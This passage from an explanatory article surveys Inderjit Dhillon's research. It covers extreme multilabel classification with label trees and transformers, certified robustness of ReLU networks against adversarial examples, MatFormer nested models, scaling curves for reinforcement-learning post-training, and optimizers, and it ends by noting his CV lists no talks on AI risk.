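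Their system, X-Transformer, instead trains the network to predict clusters of labels. It groups the 501,070 labels in the Wikipedia data into 8,192 clusters, and a linear classifier then ranks the labels inside the chosen clusters. The top-ranked label was correct for 77.3 per cent of test pages, against 68.7 per cent for Parabel. AttentionXML, a rival neural method, was only 0.3 points behind X-Transformer and did slightly better on the top three and top five labels.

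Training the network on the task was essential. When Chang and colleagues used the output of a general-purpose transformer as input to a linear label tree, the tree's precision was only 31.8 per cent, less than half of what it achieved with plain word counts.

X-Transformer was very slow to train. XR-Transformer, published in 2021, starts with a few coarse clusters and moves down the tree to finer ones, using the same network throughout. The table gives training time and precision for the top-ranked label, as Yu and colleagues report them.

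| Data set | Labels | XR-Linear | X-Transformer | XR-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-500K | 501,070 | 68.1%, 47 minutes | 77.1%, 23 days | 79.4%, 38 hours |
| Amazon-670K | 670,091 | 45.4%, 2.5 minutes | 48.1%, 21 days | 50.1%, 10.5 hours |
| Amazon-3M | 2,812,281 | 48.0%, 24 minutes | 51.2%, 23 days | 54.2%, 29 hours |

The linear models ran on a machine with 96 processors and the transformers on one with eight graphics processors, so the times reflect the hardware as well as the algorithms. A slower variant of XR-Linear reached 48.6 per cent on the largest set in 83 minutes. According to the PECOS abstract, XR-Transformer takes 100 times as long to train as this variant, but the detailed timings give a factor of 21.

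Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra computing time depends on the use. The gain is 11 points on Wikipedia pages but only 5 or 6 on the two Amazon sets. XR-Transformer also takes about 106 milliseconds to label an item from the largest set, even on a graphics processor, which is a long time for a search engine.

### Tests at Amazon

Chang and colleagues tested X-Transformer on internal Amazon data by having it suggest search phrases that advertisers might attach to their products. The labels were a million customer queries, and a query counted as correct if it had led at least one customer to click on the product. X-Transformer's first suggestion was correct 10.7 per cent more often than Parabel's. The paper gives only this relative figure for the test, so readers can't tell how often either method was right.

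At the KDD conference in 2021, Chang, Dhillon and other Amazon researchers reported on the reverse task of finding products for a customer's query, in a catalogue of around 100 million items. They used a linear label tree, a version of the method that needs little computation, because a search engine has to answer within milliseconds. The tree took 1.25 milliseconds per query and found 60.9 per cent of the relevant products within its first 100 results, against 36.8 per cent for a neural model that compared queries and products as vectors. Speed requirements had also limited the size of the neural model.

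### Wrong turns and rare labels

Beam search cannot recover a label once it has dropped the branch that contains it. In the example with a million labels, the search has to keep the right branch through two rounds of selection. If it does so 95 per cent of the time in each round, independently, it loses about one correct label in ten before the final ranking. Keeping more branches or combining several trees reduces the loss but takes more time.

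PECOS can also train each level on the wrong branches that the level above selects, so that the classifier learns to reject the wrong candidates it will receive in use. In one comparison by Chang and colleagues, this raised precision on the Wikipedia data from 71.9 to 74.7 per cent.

Some errors come from the tree itself. Liu, Chang, Dhillon and colleagues note in *Label Disentanglement in Partition-based Extreme Multilabel Classification* that most methods put each label in only one cluster, even though a label like "Apple" can mean a fruit or a brand. They let clusters overlap instead. The tree is also normally fixed before training begins, but *ELIAS*, another method from Dhillon's group, learns which labels belong to which clusters while training the rest of the model.

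Rare labels remain difficult even in a good tree. A cluster may have hundreds of training examples, but the final ranking still depends on weights for each label, which the system may have to learn from three or four examples. Labels in Amazon-670K have four on average. Precision is also a poor measure of performance on the rarest labels, since a system can score well by getting the common ones right.

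Dual encoders avoid separate weights for each label. One neural network turns both the item and the text of each label into vectors, and the system picks the labels whose vectors are closest to the item's. It can therefore score a label with few or no training examples, as long as the label has an informative name or description. Dual encoders had done poorly in extreme classification. In a paper at the 2024 ICLR conference, Dhillon, his student Nilesh Gupta and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual training loss, which makes an item's correct labels compete with one another. With a loss that removes this competition, dual encoders matched the best existing methods or beat them by up to 2 points of precision, using about a twentieth as many trainable weights. This is strong evidence that separate weights for every label are unnecessary when labels have good text, though the method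 does not help when labels are only identification numbers.

Dhillon's most recent work on search again uses trees. He lists "LLM-guided Hierarchical Retrieval" (2025), written with Gupta, Hsieh and others, among his papers in progress. The method arranges a document collection in a tree and attaches a written summary to each node. A large language model uses the summaries to choose which branches to follow, without any training on the collection. It can still choose the wrong branch, because its score for a branch depends on which others it is shown at the same time. The method corrects for this by adjusting the scores and combining them along each path, so that it can compare branches from different parts of the tree. On BRIGHT, a set of search questions that require reasoning, it found up to 9 per cent more of the relevant documents in its first 100 results than the next best method that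 used no task-specific training.

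## Neural networks, language models and public statements about AI

In 2018, while he was at Amazon, Dhillon and seven co-authors published a fast method for proving that small changes to an image cannot alter a neural network's answer. The method bears more directly on AI safety than his other work.

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total, z, through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives good answers on example data.

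An attacker can often make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels very slightly, in a pattern designed for that network. The altered picture, called an adversarial example, looks the same to a person. Researchers had proposed many defences by 2018, but several failed once attackers improved their methods. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) instead presents a way to compute, for a given image, a size of change below which no adversarial example can exist. This kind of guarantee is known as certified robustness.

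### Enclosing each ReLU between two lines

The bend in the ReLU makes exact proofs difficult. Every neuron can be on (z is positive) or off, and the number of possible on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For small changes to an image, however, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout. Only the neurons that could switch need an approximation. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

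u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

For an input z between −1 and 3, the two lines are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. At z = 0, the ReLU gives 0 and the lines give 0 and 0.75.

Consider a network with one input, x, which starts at 1 and may change by up to 2 in either direction. Its output is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, and a positive output means "cat". Since x + 1 is never negative here, the first ReLU has no effect. The second has a minus sign in front, so its upper line gives the lower bound on the output:

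(x + 1) − (0.75x + 0.75) + 0.5 = 0.25x + 0.75

This is smallest at x = −1, where it equals 0.5, so the answer is always "cat". A cruder method would use only the range of each neuron. The first lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 3, which gives a lower bound of −2.5 on the output, too low to prove that the answer is always "cat". The lines give a better bound because they account for both neurons depending on the same x.

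In a deeper network, the algorithm (Fast-Lin) finds the range of every neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to draw the lines, and moves on to the next layer. This gives a lower bound on the lead of the correct class over a rival. The algorithm then repeats the calculation for larger and smaller changes to find the largest one for which this bound stays positive. Each layer takes about as much work as the matrix products needed to run the network normally. A companion algorithm, Fast-Lip, bounds how steeply the lead can fall as the input changes, but its certificates were usually weaker. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had derived the same layer-by-layer procedure as Fast-Lin in a different way, using the theory of linear programming.

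### How good the certificates were

Weng and colleagues compared their algorithms with Reluplex, which finds the exact smallest change that fools a network. On networks with 20 neurons per layer, the size of change their algorithms certified as safe was between a third and a half of the exact minimum, and the algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster. Reluplex could not handle image networks with more than about 100 neurons.

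Methods based on linear programming, which optimise over similar approximations, usually gave certificates about 10 per cent better, and at most 35 per cent better. They took 33 to 14,000 times as long and were impractical for networks with more than 4,000 neurons.

The table gives averages over 100 images for larger networks. Each size is the most that any pixel may change, where the full range of brightness is 1. The first three networks classify handwritten digits, and the others classify small colour photographs.

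| Layers × neurons per layer | Certified safe | Successful attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.16 seconds |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.022 | 0.148 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.130 | 2.3 seconds |
| 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 26 seconds |
| 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.019 | 37 seconds |

The smallest harmful change lies between the two sizes, which differ by a factor of 4 for the shallowest network and about 20 for the deepest one shown. Most of the gap probably comes from loose certificates rather than weak attacks, because on the tiny networks the attacks came within about 20 per cent of the exact answer.

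Some looseness is unavoidable. Computer scientists already knew that finding the exact answer is NP-complete, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. Weng and colleagues proved that a good approximation is also hard to find, at least when the size of a change is measured as the sum of the changes to all the inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the right one, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

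The proof turns set cover, a known hard problem, into a network. In set cover, the goal is to pick the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. The network has an input for each set and, for each element, a neuron that switches on when any chosen set contains that element. The output becomes positive only when every element is covered, so the smallest change that flips the output corresponds to the smallest cover. The theorem is about the worst case, and the networks people train in practice may be easier.

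Verifiers have improved much since 2018. Huan Zhang, one of the paper's two lead authors, later developed α,β-CROWN with other researchers. It also passes linear bounds through the layers, but it adjusts the slopes of the lines to suit each problem and splits uncertain neurons into separate on and off cases. It won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It can handle some image networks with millions of weights, far fewer than a large language model has.

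Even a perfect certificate covers only one input at a time and one kind of change, up to the stated size. Turning a photograph by a few degrees, for example, can alter many pixels by much more than the limit. A certificate also cannot show that the original answer was correct or that the model's goals are the right ones.

### Other work on robustness

The certificates could also be used to check defences such as adversarial training, in which developers attack a network while training it and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. Adversarial training raised the average certified size for one three-layer digit network from 0.022 to 0.173, good evidence that the defence worked on those images. But in 2019, Zhang, Dhillon, Hsieh and three colleagues reported that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable on inputs far from their training data.

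Dhillon's CV lists several other papers on robustness, including one from 2019 on attacks on text classifiers and one from 2022 that proposes a customised form of adversarial training. He has also worked on learning from unreliable data, including a 2013 paper on examples with wrong labels and a 2025 method for choosing a good subset of a noisy data set.

### Gemini and MatFormer

Since Dhillon joined Google, much of his research has been about language models. His CV lists an interest in both stages of Gemini's training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with selected examples and rewards. He is listed as an author of Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.5 (2024) and Gemini 2.5 (2025). Both reports have very long author lists, which don't show what each person contributed.

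Dhillon is a co-author of *MatFormer* (Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2023), which was presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The paper addresses a practical problem, which is that developers usually train models in only a few sizes. The Llama 2 family, for instance, has models with 34 and 70 billion parameters (weights), so someone whose hardware could run 40 billion has to use the 34-billion model. The team trained one model that contains smaller usable models, like a set of Russian dolls. Devvrit Khatri, the first author, is one of Dhillon's doctoral students, and Prateek Jain, a former student, was one of the project's two leaders.

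The nesting is in the feed-forward blocks, which account for around 60 per cent of a transformer's size and computation. Each block has a row of hidden neurons. The smallest of the four models uses the first eighth of the row, the second uses the first quarter, the third uses the first half, and the largest uses all of it. At every training step, the algorithm picks one of the four sizes at random and updates only that model's weights. Since all four models share the first eighth, training leads those neurons to perform the most important computations.

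After training, a developer can also choose a different size for each layer. With ten layers and four sizes, there are more than a million combinations. Most never occur in training, yet they work well if the size increases gradually from the early layers to the later ones. In tests with a language model of 850 million parameters, a mixed model that used 55 per cent of the computing power lost about 1 per cent in accuracy, compared with 2 per cent for the closest of the four trained sizes.

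The four trained sizes also did slightly better than separate models of the same sizes. Training the nested model took as much computing as training the four separate ones, so it saves computing only when a developer wants many sizes.

Nested models also tend to give the same answers, which helps with speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several words and a large one checks them all at once. The nested pair generated text up to 16 per cent faster than the large model alone, compared with 10 per cent for a separately trained pair. The benefit was larger in image search, where a company can index its pictures once with the large model and process each query with a smaller one. This cut the computing for a query by 40 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Separately trained models fail almost completely at this because they represent images in incompatible ways.

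The experiments stopped at 850 million parameters, but Google has since used the design in a larger product. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n*, its Gemma 3n model for phones and other small devices has a smaller model trained inside it. Campus Technology's *Google Launches Lightweight Gemma 3n, Expanding Edge AI Efforts* (2025) reports that the two models have 8 and 5 billion parameters and need about 3 and 2 gigabytes of memory. Other memory-saving techniques also help keep memory use that low. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* explains that developers can also assemble versions of intermediate size.

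### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

Dhillon's other large study of language models is about reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Companies were spending rapidly growing amounts on this, but had no reliable way to tell from a short run how a long one would turn out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a formula for the share of problems solved, R, after an amount of computing C:

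R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.3 and has a ceiling of 0.6, with B = 2. It reaches 0.45 at C_mid and 0.57 at three times that amount. Increasing the computing to ten times C_mid adds less than 0.03.

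The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Eight of its nine authors were affiliated with Meta or did the work there. The paper lists the ninth, Dhillon, under UT Austin rather than Google.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. Khatri and colleagues first tested design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see whether each still helped.

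Rounding error, a main subject of Dhillon's early research, had a surprisingly large effect. The system generates answers with one piece of software and updates the model with another. Because the two programs round numbers differently, they compute slightly different probabilities for each word, which disrupts training. Researchers at the Chinese company MiniMax had found that more precise arithmetic in the final layer helps. In one early experiment, this change raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

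Most of the other choices also mattered less once they were combined. Removing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling and mainly slowed progress towards it. Three identical runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences mean little.

For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. ScaleRL consists entirely of existing techniques, but its ceiling of 0.61 was higher than those of four published recipes, including DeepSeek's.

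Some changes that looked bad in short runs gave better results in long ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach, as did using larger batches of problems. A bigger model helped most, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include the study. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 16 expert networks, passed the smaller model's final score using a sixth of the computation.

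The forecasts are convincing over the range tested, but they extended runs to only two or three times their length, so they are weaker evidence about a run ten times as long. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems and had answers that a program could check, so the curve may not predict performance on unfamiliar or open-ended tasks.

### Attention and optimizers

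Two further projects with Sai Surya Duvvuri, another of Dhillon's students, aim to make training more effective. The attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words, often passes back only a very weak training signal. *LASER* (Duvvuri and Dhillon, 2024) changes the mechanism to address this, and the change raised average accuracy by up to 1.44 per cent in tests on language models.

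The second project is about optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights. An ideal optimizer would account for how all the weights in a layer interact, but for a layer with a million weights, that takes a table of a trillion numbers. *CASPR*, by Dhillon and Duvvuri, explains how Kronecker products can approximate this table with two much smaller ones, one for the layer's rows and one for its columns. If the layer is square, they have only two million entries in total. In *Combining Axes Preconditioners through Kronecker Approximation for Deep Learning*, Duvvuri, Devvrit and colleagues (2024) combined the small tables more accurately than an earlier method, Shampoo, and got better results than with Shampoo or the widely used Adam optimizer on several tasks.

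### Public statements about AI risk

The talks listed on Dhillon's CV are all on technical subjects, such as MatFormer (University of Chicago, April 2024) and Kronecker-product optimizers (a numerical linear algebra symposium, June 2025). None is about AI risk, regulation or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He may have taken a position on these issues elsewhere, since a CV would not normally include interviews, social media posts or signatures on open letters.
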